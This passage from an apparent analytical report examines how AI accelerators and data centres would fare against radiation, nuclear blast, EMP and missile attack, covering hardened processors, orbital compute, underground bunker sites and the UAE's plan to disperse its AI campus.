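The RAD5545's speed and bandwidth figures come from BAE Systems, and its clock speed comes from a marketplace listing, satsearch's *RAD5545™ SpaceVPX single-board computer*. The HPSC figure is an estimate, 500 times the speed of the RAD750. It assumes that NASA was comparing the HPSC with the RAD750, which ETN's *Space exploration needs new MPUs* (2026) calls the agency's de facto choice. The figures also count different kinds of arithmetic, and Trillium's counts short 16-bit operations that suit AI models.

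Even so, matching the arithmetic of one Trillium chip would take about 4,600 HPSC chips, or about 250,000 RAD5545 boards drawing nearly 9 megawatts. The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller, with Trillium having about 130 times as much as the RAD5545. The radiation-hardened boards also have little memory by AI standards. The RAD5545 board has 4 gigabytes, and the standard RAD750 boards that BAE Systems describes have 36 to 128 megabytes.

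### Why hardened chips are so slow

Manufacturing accounts for much of the difference. BAE makes the fully hardened RAD750 with a 150-nanometre process, which leading commercial manufacturers used around 2000. Larger transistors switch more slowly, and far fewer fit on a chip. Redundant circuits also take up some of the space that a commercial designer would use for computing.

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) describes radiation-hardened components as expensive, slower than unhardened ones and generally several manufacturing generations behind, and rules them out for affordable AI in orbit. The lag is shrinking for some parts. The paper reports that SpaceX's Starlink satellites use hardened versions of an 18-nanometre controller and a 7-nanometre AMD chip.

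Small orders keep the price high. BAE's datasheet lists 28 more RAD750s launched after the first missions. That number is probably out of date, because the datasheet still calls the RAD750 the most powerful hardened processor ever developed, and the RAD5545 has since overtaken it. Even several hundred would be a tiny order for a chip factory. The price usually quoted for a RAD750 board, around $200,000, dates from the early 2000s, and the datasheets give no price.

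Development costs make such prices plausible. NASA awarded Microchip a $50 million contract for the HPSC in 2022, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Microchip's New Microprocessor to Enable Generational Leap in Spaceflight Computing*, and Microchip added its own money. If Microchip sold 1,000 chips, NASA's share alone would be $50,000 per chip, compared with $50 if the same sum were spread over a million accelerators.

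Qualification also takes years. Microchip launched the first devices in the family two years after winning the contract (Microchip, 2024), and NASA was still testing the processor almost two years after that. In that time, AI companies moved through several generations of accelerators. Spacecraft designers accept the delay because nobody can replace a processor that fails on the way to Mars.

Even these ratings do not prove that a chip would survive a nearby nuclear explosion. The radiation specifications in BAE's datasheets cover total dose, single-particle upsets and latch-up, but not neutrons or the prompt flash. A military buyer would need separate tests for those.

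### Google's tests on a commercial accelerator

Google tested commercial chips for Project Suncatcher, its plan for AI data centres made up of many solar-powered satellites. Its researchers put a Trillium TPU and its host server in a proton beam at a cyclotron in Davis, California. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes the results as the first published for a high-performance AI accelerator. *EdgeCortix SAKURA-I Machine-Learning, PCIe Accelerator SEE Proton Test* (Roffe, Stansberry and colleagues, 2024) records an earlier NASA test of a smaller commercial accelerator.

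The team kept the heat sinks on so the chip could run at full power, and sent the protons in from below, through the circuit board. The beam was wide enough to cover the processor and the memory stacks beside it. The chip ran memory tests, arithmetic tests and a transformer (the kind of model behind today's chatbots) while the team increased the dose and recorded errors.

The memory degraded first, with its stress tests giving irregular results after 2,000 rad. The other tests, including the transformer, ran correctly up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose the team gave a single chip, and the accumulated dose caused no permanent failure. In Google's planned orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminium, a chip would receive about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. The memory can therefore take nearly three times the expected mission dose before its results become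 irregular, and the rest of the chip can take at least twenty times that dose.

Upsets were more frequent. On average, the chip produced a wrong result without warning once every 14 to 20 rad, depending on the task. Once every 44 rad, its memory had an error that the built-in codes could not correct. At 150 rad a year, each chip would have about nine silent errors and three or four uncorrectable memory errors. The host server's processor and memory would together crash the server about once every 17 months.

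Google's team thinks the silent errors are probably acceptable for inference (running a trained model). A chip that answers one query a second would get about one in 3 million wrong. Training is harder, because one bad number can spread into later steps. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 240 silent errors a day, and the researchers say the effect on training needs more study.

Software can catch some of these errors. *AI Infrastructure in Space* recommends layers of protection, including repeating critical calculations, saving copies regularly and checking whether outputs are plausible. Besides causing errors in an accelerator, a particle can also corrupt a driver, the operating system or a data packet. The survey still regards the reliability of commercial parts in space as uncertain, and error patterns vary with the chip's design and the precision of its arithmetic.

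The tests also give some indication of the chip's tolerance to neutron damage, because fast protons displace atoms much as fast neutrons do. One rad in Google's beam corresponds to 7.9 million protons per square centimetre, so 15,000 rad corresponds to about 1.2 × 10¹¹. The chip kept working after roughly the exposure at which the most sensitive transistors fail, according to Glasstone and Dolan's figures. How much more it could withstand is unknown.

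### Chips, people and fallout

For a computer on the ground, total dose matters more than the upset rates in the proton tests. Fallout exposes indoor equipment mainly to gamma rays, which add to the total dose but spread their energy too thinly to flip individual bits as protons do. A data centre in a fallout zone should therefore have far fewer upsets per rad than Google measured.

A radiation dose of 450 rad kills half the people exposed to it. The TPU's memory began to show irregularities at more than four times that dose, and its other circuits still worked at 33 times. The RAD5545 is rated for more than 200 times that dose, and the fully hardened RAD750 for more than 2,000 times.

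If very heavy fallout delivered 10,000 rad outdoors over several weeks, three feet of earth would let through at most 0.4% of it, or 40 rad. This upper limit is based on Glasstone and Dolan's figures for gamma rays from the explosion itself, which penetrate better than those from fallout. Both the staff and the chips could keep working indoors, because 40 rad is less than a tenth of the lethal dose and a fiftieth of the dose at which the TPU's memory became irregular.

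The upper floors of an ordinary building would let through 80% of the outside dose, or 8,000 rad, which would kill everyone who stayed there. That is well above the dose at which the TPU's memory began to show irregularities, but within the range that Google tested for its other circuits. Commercial accelerators might therefore survive doses that would kill their operators, and a site designed to keep its staff alive through fallout would also protect its accelerators.

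The evidence for this conclusion comes largely from tests of one type of accelerator. A data centre also needs power supplies, storage drives, cooling sensors and other electronics that might fail earlier. The tests delivered the dose in minutes or hours, while fallout would deliver it over weeks. Many transistors partly recover when the dose arrives slowly, but some types used in power regulators degrade more than they would from the same dose delivered quickly.

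Google's tests did not reproduce the prompt flash. The strongest beam delivered 1,000 rad a minute, or 17 rad a second, about 60 million times slower than the billion rad a second in the example above. Close to an explosion, a commercial accelerator could crash or latch up even where the total dose was too low to hurt anyone. Three feet of earth would weaken the flash several hundredfold, and a deep tunnel would stop it. Hardened processors are therefore useful mainly where thick shielding is impossible, as in a missile or satellite. On the ground, an AI developer could get much more computing power by putting commercial chips behind concrete or earth than by using hardened ones.

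### Data centres in orbit

In November 2025, the AI start-up Starcloud launched an Nvidia H100, a powerful commercial accelerator from 2022, into space. *Space-CIM* (2026) describes it as the first H100 used in orbit and reports that, among other tasks, it trained nanoGPT, a small language model. This shows that an unhardened accelerator can run in orbit, but one satellite gives little idea of how often such chips fail there. Starcloud raised another $250 million in August 2026, at a valuation of $2.3 billion (Jewett, 2026, *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation*).

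On 25 November 2026 the US government authorised SpaceX to launch up to one million data-centre satellites (AFP, 2026, *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites*). The satellites, called Starmind, would be 70 to 75 metres long and orbit at 500 to 1,002 km (Szondy, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, 2026). The first has to be in orbit by 2033 (*FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers*, Aviation Week).

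Hardware may fly much sooner. On 1 December, Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a computer it is designing with SpaceX for these satellites. *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives 2027 as the launch date. According to *Nvidia and SpaceX Will Put Vera Rubin AI Supercomputers in Orbit* (Faisal, 2026), the computer contains 72 Nvidia Rubin GPUs, weighs about half a tonne, is radiation-tolerant and can recover from upsets caused by cosmic rays. A single system would have far more computing power than all the RAD750s ever launched combined.

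Google plans to launch two Suncatcher prototypes by early 2027 with the satellite company Planet. It has also booked a heavy-lift rocket from Blue Origin for later satellites (Jewett, 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*). A smaller start-up, Orbital, raised $5 million and is preparing a test mission for 2027 (Tarre, 2026, *Orbital raises USD $5 million for AI compute satellites*). At the end of 2026, computing in orbit consists of small demonstrations, and the large constellations are still being planned.

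A nuclear war confined to the ground might leave such satellites unharmed. They run on solar power and need no diesel, but people on Earth could make little use of them without working ground stations or radio terminals.

### A nuclear burst in space

A nuclear explosion in space would threaten satellites in two stages, starting with the flash, which would reach them with no air to absorb it. A 1-megaton explosion that released 0.3% of its energy as gamma rays would give silicon 100 km away a dose of about 28 rad. If the dose arrived within 20 nanoseconds, the dose rate would exceed a billion rad a second. At 1,000 km, the dose and dose rate would both be a hundred times lower. A 10 mm layer of aluminium would stop very little of the gamma radiation. The X-rays from the flash would also induce currents inside every satellite in view of the explosion.

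If satellites orbited at 600 km and were spread evenly around the globe, a burst at 400 km, the height of Starfish Prime, would have a direct line of sight to about one in seven of them. But the example cluster in Google's design places 81 satellites within a circle with a radius of 1 km, so a burst that damaged one would probably damage them all.

The second stage could affect satellites that the Earth had shielded from the flash. Like Starfish Prime, the explosion would leave a belt of trapped electrons, and satellites would absorb radiation each time they crossed it. If the belt raised the dose behind Google's shielding a hundredfold, to 15,000 rad a year, the TPU's memory would reach the dose at which irregularities began in about seven weeks, and the whole chip would reach the highest dose tested in a year. The actual increase would depend on the weapon, the burst's location and altitude,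 and the satellites' orbits.

The shielding would stop many of these electrons. A standard approximation gives the distance that an electron of energy E, in millions of electronvolts (MeV), travels through matter as

R = 0.53E − 0.106 grams per square centimetre.

Ten millimetres of aluminium, or 2.7 grams per square centimetre, can stop electrons of up to about 5 MeV. Most electrons from a nuclear explosion have less energy than that, although they produce some penetrating X-rays as they stop. The accelerators might therefore survive longer than the solar panels, which cannot be covered by a centimetre of metal because they need sunlight. The satellites would gradually lose power as the radiation belt damaged the panels.

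On Earth, technicians replace failed TPUs by hand. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider this impractical in orbit and suggest launching spare chips instead. Spares would help with scattered failures, but any on the same satellites would pass through the same radiation belt as the chips they are meant to replace.

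## Commercial data centres in bunkers and mines

Several companies already house ordinary servers underground and rent out the space. District Energy's *Bunkers, Mines, and Caverns* (2026) describes underground data centres as a small but growing niche, mostly in retired mines and bunkers in North America and northern Europe. According to Miller's *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (2026), building underground is expensive, and most operators reuse existing spaces.

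Many operators advertise protection against bombs or electromagnetic pulse (EMP). The evidence may be a test to a named standard, the site's earlier military or civil defence design, or only the operator's word. At the sites below, only one small room appears to have passed an EMP test, and no operator seems to have published blast test results.

| Site | Depth | Power | Protection claimed | Basis |
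|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shielded room at Boyers, Pennsylvania | 78 m | 0.2 MW | EMP | tested to the US military standard |
| Iron Mountain's data centre at Boyers | 67 m | 15.5 MW | EMP, natural disasters | advertised |
| Bahnhof's Pionen bunker, Stockholm | 30 m | about 1 MW (estimate) | hydrogen bomb | inherited |
| "Swiss Fort Knox", two bunkers in the Alps | – | – | "nuke-proof" | inherited |
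| Oracle, Jerusalem | 50 m | – | rockets, missiles, car bombs | advertised |
| Tencent, Guizhou, China | – | about 20 MW in the tunnels (estimate) | "bomb shelter" | advertised |
| Intacture, a working mine in the Dolomites | 40–100 m | 6 MW | physical, seismic and electromagnetic risks | advertised |

### The mine at Boyers

Iron Mountain, a records-storage company, runs a data centre in a limestone mine that closed in the 1950s. The company's web page *When Security & Compliance Matter Most* gives the site a "total potential capacity" of 40 megawatts, presumably after expansion. The company promises "natural immunity" from electromagnetic pulses (EMP). It lists more than a dozen certificates, in areas such as information security, privacy and energy management, but none for EMP or blast.

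The evidence is better for one room. In June 2014 EMP GRID Services (2014) announced that it had built a 2,000-square-foot (186-square-metre) data centre to MIL-STD-188-125 for an insurance company, and said it was tested and certified. TechCentral.ie's *New DC protects against solar storms and nuclear EMPs* (2014) places it in Boyers. It is probably in Iron Mountain's mine, because Cyber Innovation Labs (2013), one of the firms behind the room, had already opened a disaster recovery centre there for an insurer. The announcement gives no shielding measurements, so outsiders have only the company's word that the room meets the standard.

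The room's 200 kilowatts is about 1.3% of the power at Iron Mountain's data centre. Kris Domich of Cyber Innovation Labs told TechCentral.ie that the insurer wanted to protect its data, and that a pulse could erase disks by disturbing their magnetic fields. The second point is almost certainly wrong. The magnetic part of a 50,000-volt-per-metre pulse is

B = E/c = 50,000 / (3 × 10⁸) = 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ tesla,

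about three times the Earth's own field, and hard disks keep their data in fields more than a thousand times stronger. The electronics that read the disk are at greater risk than the data.

Demand for such rooms seems to have been weak. Lee Kirby of the Uptime Institute, which advises data centre owners, said in the same article that EMP protection "gets pushed way down the line" when companies weigh costs against probabilities. ABB's *Managing for the threat from Electromagnetic Interference* mentions about 50 "EMP-proof" data centres in the United States, many of them financial, but does not name the sites or cite a source.

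### Protection inherited from the Cold War

Pionen, under a park in Stockholm, is the best-known converted bunker. The Swedish internet provider Bahnhof opened it as a data centre in 2008 and fitted it with waterfalls, greenhouses and two diesel engines made for submarines. *The Art of the Data Center* (Alger, 2012) gives 500 square metres of server space and an average of 5.7 kilowatts per cabinet. If each cabinet takes up 2.5 square metres including the aisles, the space fits 200 cabinets, which would together draw about 1.1 megawatts.

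ABC News' *Cold War Meets Sci-Fi?* (2013) reports that the shelter was "originally built to withstand the blast of a hydrogen bomb". But a Bahnhof representative told Alger that the rock would not protect against a hydrogen bomb "outside the door", although the computers would probably survive a hit somewhere in Stockholm, even if people did not. By the Pentagon's rule of thumb, even a 1-kiloton explosion on the surface above could destroy a site this shallow.

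Even the modest claim is hard to check. Miller dates the shelter to 1943, before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, so any nuclear rating must come from later work. Bahnhof later blasted out another 4,000 cubic metres of rock and altered the entrance. An engineer would have to assess the present structure, including its doors and air shaft, before anyone could rely on the old rating.

Bahnhof is converting a second bunker, in Gothenburg, with 6,000 square metres of floor space and a nine-metre ceiling. Datacenter Forum reports that workers began blasting out the space for a public shelter during the Second World War, and it later became a protected factory for the bearing maker SKF.

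The Swiss case is less well documented. DCD's *From the mushroom cloud to cloud computing* (2025), an anthropologist's essay in a trade magazine, says that Mount10 converted two bunkers in 1996 and nicknamed them the Swiss Fort Knox. The essay puts "nuke-proof" in quotation marks, gives no figures for depth or power, and cites no test. It also describes how operators use the dramatic settings to win customers. Bahnhof's representative told Alger that clients like the solid feeling of the rock, although most failures come from human error.

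### Newer sites

Oracle's cloud centre in Jerusalem opened in October 2021. According to DCD, it has four floors of computers below five levels of car park and a 17-storey building. DCD gives its area as both 14,000 square metres and 460,000 square feet, but the second figure is about three times the first. Oracle's Israel manager said the services would keep running through a direct hit by a rocket or missile (Scheer, 2021). This claim concerns conventional weapons and does not extend to nuclear blast or EMP. DCD reported that Oracle's chief executive later announced a second Israeli site, also nine floors down.

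Tencent's complex in Guizhou is mostly above ground. According to Xinhua's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023), its tunnels account for just over 30,000 of its 470,000 square metres and hold a sixth of its 300,000 servers. If those 50,000 servers were ordinary ones drawing 400 watts each, they would need 20 megawatts. Zhang's *Small and Close or Big and Far Away* describes five tunnels, each 15 metres high, with huge concrete buttresses.

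The term "bomb shelter" comes from press coverage such as Deng's *Tencent builds giant bomb shelter in remote Chinese province Guizhou*. Tencent announced the project on 1 April as an "AI Ecological Goose Factory", according to DCD. SHINE's *Tencent opens big data center in Guizhou* reports that the core facilities need no day-to-day staff, so they might keep running after a nuclear attack while fallout kept people away, if the electricity lasted.

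Intacture, a data centre in a working dolomite mine in northern Italy, opened in June 2026 and cost more than €50 million. Gpi's *A European First from Italy's National Recovery Plan* (2026), a press release from one of the owners, claims that 90 million cubic metres of rock provide natural protection against electromagnetic risks. The site's two certificates, ANSI/TIA-942 Rating IV and ISO 22237 Class 4, cover reliability, mainly the ability to keep working when a component fails. The second is "by Design", which normally means that the certifier checked the plans.

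### How a pulse gets past the rock

Rock does weaken a radio wave, but by an amount that depends heavily on how wet it is. For fairly dry rock and the higher frequencies in E1, the loss is roughly

A = 1,640 σ / √ε decibels per metre,

where σ is the rock's electrical conductivity in siemens per metre and ε, its permittivity relative to empty space, is about 6. Dry granite might have a conductivity of 10⁻⁴, so 30 metres of it would provide only 2 dB. Damp limestone might conduct ten times as well, and 67 metres of it would provide about 45 dB. The military standard requires 80.

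Metal lines from the surface can carry a surge into an underground data centre despite the surrounding rock, as they can at Cheyenne Mountain. Michael Caruso of the shielding company ETS-Lindgren, quoted in the EMP GRID Services announcement, said that people had "mistakenly and incorrectly" considered underground facilities protected.

Every site in the table has connections to the surface. Electricity and network cables enter Pionen from several directions, and its ventilation shaft runs to the top of the hill. At Intacture, a 40-metre vertical shaft joins the server rooms to the offices above. The builders laid 54.4 kilometres of cable, presumably most of it underground, and 3.1 kilometres of pipe in the first phase.

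A second power line or cooling circuit protects against breakdowns but adds a point of entry. Iron Mountain advertises two power feeds and more than ten network providers, although fibre links would add little risk.

A metal enclosure shields equipment from electromagnetic pulse with or without rock around it. ETS-Lindgren's *Public Utility* (2023) describes one in a commercial building in Cedar Park, Texas, that met or exceeded the military standard in tests. The enclosure's filters serve a 6.5-megawatt power supply, more than 30 times that of the room at Boyers.

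Operators of old bunkers could pay to add such enclosures. Caruso (2015) told a congressional hearing that protecting 44,000 square feet (4,100 square metres) had cost about $8 million in a new utility building and would cost about $16 million in an existing one. At the rate for an existing building, about $364 per square foot, shielding all of Iron Mountain's space at Boyers would cost about $120 million. This is only a rough estimate, because a mine differs from an office building.

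### Why most of these sites hold backups

Much of the equipment in these halls was designed for low-power servers. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, describes AI racks rising above 400 kilowatts each, as much power as 70 average cabinets at Pionen use. The whole Pionen bunker could power two such racks, and the shielded room at Boyers could not power one.

Removing the heat is harder still. The cold rock looks like a natural heat sink, but heat moves through it slowly. If the walls of a tunnel stay warmer than the surrounding rock by ΔT, the average flow into each square metre over a time t is

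q = 2kΔT / √(πDt),

where k is the rock's thermal conductivity and D its thermal diffusivity, a measure of how fast warmth spreads. For dolomite, k is about 4 watts per metre per degree and D about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ square metres per second. With walls 20°C warmer than the rock, q averages about 12 watts per square metre in the first year. Intacture's two tunnels, each 170 metres long, 12 wide and 7 high, have about 12,900 square metres of floor, walls and ceiling. They would lose about 160 kilowatts to the rock, less than 3% of the site's 6 megawatts, and the share would fall every year.

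Intacture cools its servers mainly with outside air and expects to run its chillers for about three months a year, according to Il Post's *In Trentino hanno messo un data center dentro una montagna* (2026). Bahnhof considered drilling for cool rock but concluded that this would eventually warm the whole mountain, and it also uses outside air. Both sites would have trouble running if an explosion blocked their air supply.

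Boyers has an advantage here because it releases heat into an underground reservoir. Iron Mountain gives the reservoir's area as 100 acres, whereas the Better Buildings Solution Center's *Iron Mountain Data Centers*, a US Department of Energy page, gives 35. Depending on which area is correct, each metre of the reservoir's depth could absorb 15.5 megawatts of heat for between 4 and 13 days while warming by 10°C. If the reservoir is several metres deep, the data centre could reject its heat for weeks without using outside air, though it would still need electricity.

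Old halls are also hard to enlarge. By 2012 Pionen's cabinets were almost full, and Bahnhof's representative regretted not blasting out more space. The conversion had taken about two and a half years, twice as long as planned, and he was not sure he would do it again.

Underground data centres suit banks and insurers that want a second copy of their records in a secure place, since storing it takes little power. Iron Mountain markets its Boyers mine for disaster recovery, and Tencent said it would keep its most important data in Guizhou. A company training an AI model needs far more electricity and can store copies of the weights elsewhere, so building above ground has usually been cheaper.

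### Accelerators underground

A large modern mine can avoid most of these limits. Lefdal, a former olivine mine on the Norwegian coast, has held a data centre since 2017. Its halls lie 700 metres inside the mountain and 60 metres below sea level, according to DCD's *Data mining* (2025). The halls can hold liquid-cooled racks of 300 kilowatts, and heat exchangers cooled by water from a deep fjord can remove 90 megawatts of heat. DCD reports that customers use 80 megawatts, but Datacenter Forum gives 80 megawatts as the capacity available after a new grid connection, so actual use may be lower.

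Lefdal's operator placed the new transformers inside the mountain to protect them from intruders and drones. DCD lists gates, access controls and tracking devices as security measures, but does not mention blast doors or EMP shielding. There is therefore no published evidence that Lefdal is hardened against a nuclear attack, although the site has plenty of rock and power.

Its best-documented accelerators are the 304 Nvidia GH200 chips in Olivia, a Norwegian research supercomputer. Olivia draws 219 kilowatts, about 0.3% of the 80 megawatts. Sigma2, the state company that owns Olivia, says in *Norway's most powerful supercomputer has arrived in Nordfjordeid* (2025) that the machine has 17 times the computing capacity of Norway's previous national systems.

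Intacture also has an AI cluster, which Gpi rates at about 200 petaflops (200 million billion operations a second) for inference. That equals about 220 of Google's Trillium chips if Gpi counts 16-bit operations, and fewer if it counts the lower-precision operations often used for inference. In October 2026 Il Post reported that the site would be fully operational within weeks, when its first customers were due to arrive.

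Ordinary AI campuses are much larger. The research group Epoch AI, in *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), estimates that one site in Inner Mongolia has 221 megawatts of power for computing and the equivalent of 123,000 Nvidia H100s. Olivia's GH200s contain processors of the same generation as the H100, so the campus has roughly 400 times Olivia's accelerator capacity.

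## The plan to disperse and bury the United Arab Emirates' AI campus

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is considering putting part of one of the world's largest AI campuses underground, after Iranian attacks on other data centres in the region. The 5-gigawatt project in Abu Dhabi began as an ordinary surface campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. The AI company G42, which the UAE's national security adviser controls, leads the work. The project's first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster whose partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

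### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

In February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, which fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March something struck an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centre in the UAE, and the site caught fire and temporarily lost power. A day later drones hit a second AWS site in the UAE and damaged one in Bahrain, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* calls these strikes probably the first publicly confirmed case of combat damage to a very large data centre run by a US company.

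AWS reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) points out that the sites had guards, fences and cameras, which keep out intruders but do not stop missiles. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS already expected a prolonged recovery.

AWS divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres within 100 km of one another. If one zone fails, the others are supposed to take over. In Bahrain the damage reached several zones, more than AWS had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Bahrain's main island is only about 50 km long, so any zones there have to be close together.

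*Iran hits Amazon Web Services building in Bahrain* (Free Press Journal) describes a second disruption by drones in Bahrain, and *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) describes another Iranian strike at the start of April. A ceasefire in June soon collapsed. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed the Amazon site with cruise missiles, according to *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). AWS did not confirm the strike on its status page, and its Bahrain region was already offline, so it is hard to tell how much damage the missiles added.

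On 15 September AWS told customers that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. A model's weights are files too, so a copy on another continent would survive an attack like this one. The machines are harder to replace. Six months after the first strikes, AWS was still working on new infrastructure and had no date for restoring service.

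### From one campus to several sites

In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video that included a map of the site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and which Iran attacked during the war. Iran had also named 18 technology companies, including Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and G42, as legitimate targets.

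Reuters reported the change of plan on 11 September, in a story that The Straits Times published as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Its six unnamed sources, who included a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives, said the project would now probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of a single campus of 10 square miles (26 square kilometres). Work on the first gigawatt would continue at the original site, with some changes to protect it from air attack.

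The sources described these measures:

- drone and missile interceptors, and equipment to jam drones
- blast-resistant concrete
- backup power and cooling
- some data centres underground
- facilities for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, possibly inside mountains

Most of the UAE is flat desert, but Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, in the north and northeast, have mountains. Warner (2026) notes in *UAE infrastructure moves underground* that the country is also considering underground facilities at Dubai's new main airport.

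It is unclear how much of this the UAE will build. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan or how it would affect the cost and schedule (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*). G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under continuous review. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described a single 5-gigawatt campus, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. G42 may not have announced the change, or the government may not have settled on it.

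The main tenant is also uncertain. In September the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had paused its plan to lease space, according to a summary by the Russian state agency ПРАЙМ, *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* found that OpenAI had signed no lease, although officials had expected it to take a fifth of the capacity (Tom's Hardware, *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*). OpenAI had told Reuters that it was making "good progress". On 2 November Stanciuc's *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (2026) reported that the company had signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi. Judging by the title, these are about using AI, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI will lease space in the data centre.

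The war has not stopped construction in the region. The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* reports that the US government eased its export rules this year so that G42 can buy advanced chips without asking permission each time.

### What the measures would protect against

The measures all suit a war with Iran, which has many drones and missiles but is not known to have a nuclear weapon. None of the reports mentions protection against EMP, such as a metal shield or filters on the power lines. Some of the measures would still help in a nuclear attack. The table gives a rough assessment based on the effects described in earlier sections.

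| Measure | Drones and conventional missiles | Nuclear blast and radiation | High-altitude EMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several sites | limits the loss from one attack | attacker needs a weapon for each site | almost no help |
| Interceptors | stop some | might stop some warheads | little help against a distant burst |
| Jamming | diverts some drones | no help | no help |
| Blast-resistant concrete | protects against near misses | helps only far from the explosion | little help |
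| Underground halls | stop most warheads | good against fallout, some help against blast | little help without a shield |
| Halls inside mountains | strongest protection | strongest protection | depends on the cables and pipes |
| Backup power and cooling | shortens outages | helps if the backups survive | helps if the backups have their own protection |

Suppose an attacker fires 20 missiles, the defences stop 90% of them, and a single hit disables a whole site. If all 20 are aimed at one campus, the chance that at least one gets through is

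1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%.

With five equal sites and four missiles aimed at each, the chance of losing any given site falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The owner would lose about a third of the computing on average, and the chance of losing all five sites would be about 1 in 200.

The advantage depends on defending every site equally well. If the same interceptors are spread so thinly that they stop only 70% of the missiles, each site's chance of being hit rises to 76%, and dispersal helps little. One hit would also be unlikely to disable a 10-square-mile campus unless it struck something the buildings share, such as a main substation. Dispersal therefore helps most if each site has its own power and cooling.

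Separate sites may still share their links to the rest of the world. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told DefenseScoop that the region has few fibre routes and landing points for undersea cables, and that damage to them could make it hard to move computing work elsewhere. Distance is a smaller problem within the UAE. Light takes about a millisecond to travel 200 km through fibre, a delay that hardly matters when answering users' questions. Training one model across several sites, however, would need very fast links.

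Dispersal clearly helps against nuclear blast. A single 1-megaton weapon could flatten nearly the whole original campus, while an attacker would need a separate weapon for each site if they were tens of miles apart. But Vermeer estimates that a high-altitude burst can produce close to its full electromagnetic field over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, and the UAE covers only about 84,000. This area is crescent-shaped and would not fit the country exactly, but one burst could still expose most or all of the sites. Interceptors that guard a single site would probably not reach a warhead exploding 75 km up and a few hundred kilometres away.

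Blast-resistant concrete made for drones is no substitute for a nuclear rating, even at the same pressure. By the Newmark and Hansen formula used earlier for Cheyenne Mountain, a 50 kg warhead, about the size that many long-range drones carry, produces roughly 14 psi at 10 metres and 2 psi at 30 metres. A 1-megaton explosion on the ground produces 2 psi at about 8 km. The duration of the pressure grows with the cube root of the yield, so the nuclear blast wave lasts longer by a factor of

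(1,000,000 tonnes / 0.05 tonnes)^(1/3) ≈ 270.

The drone's blast ends in about a hundredth of a second, before a heavy wall has moved far. The nuclear blast pushes for seconds, so a wall that survives the drone may still collapse under it.

Burying the halls would protect them more. A few metres of earth and concrete would stop the blast and fragments from most drones. The same cover would block nearly all the radiation from fallout, so the UAE could get good fallout protection without planning for it. A buried hall needs a strong roof, because three metres of soil weighs about 5 tonnes per square metre. Fadilpasic (2026), in *There's A Big Problem With Building Data Centers Underground*, lists waterproofing, ventilation and humidity control as further costs, and notes that expanding the hall later means digging again.

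Larry Hall, who sells space in converted bunkers in Kansas, told Semafor (*Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*) that a new underground data centre hardened against nuclear attack costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, twice as much as one above ground. Hall has a commercial interest in the subject, and building in the Gulf may cost more. If the 1-gigawatt cluster needed 4 million square feet, the extra $1,000 per square foot would come to $4 billion, or 13% of its $30 billion budget.

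### Removing the heat

A buried hall still has to get rid of its heat, and this limits how much of a data centre can go underground. Take a 100-megawatt site, the size of the one that the UAE company Khazna was building in Ajman, according to Barakat (2025), writing for S&P Global. If water carries the heat away and warms by 10°C on the way, the flow has to be

Q = P / (ρ c ΔT) = 10⁸ / (1,000 × 4,186 × 10) = 2.4 cubic metres a second,

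where P is the power in watts, ρ is the density of water, c is its heat capacity and ΔT is the rise in temperature. At 3 metres a second, this flow fills a cross-section of 0.8 square metres.

Without an EMP shield, the hall would need only a single pipe, a metre wide, in each direction. In a shielded hall, the military standard limits a simple pipe to 11.7 cm, so the builder would need about 75 narrow cells in each direction. Each set of 75 could fit inside one pipe a little over a metre wide. A gigawatt needs ten times as much, or 24 cubic metres of water a second and about 750 cells each way. The full 5 gigawatts would need about 3,700 cells each way.

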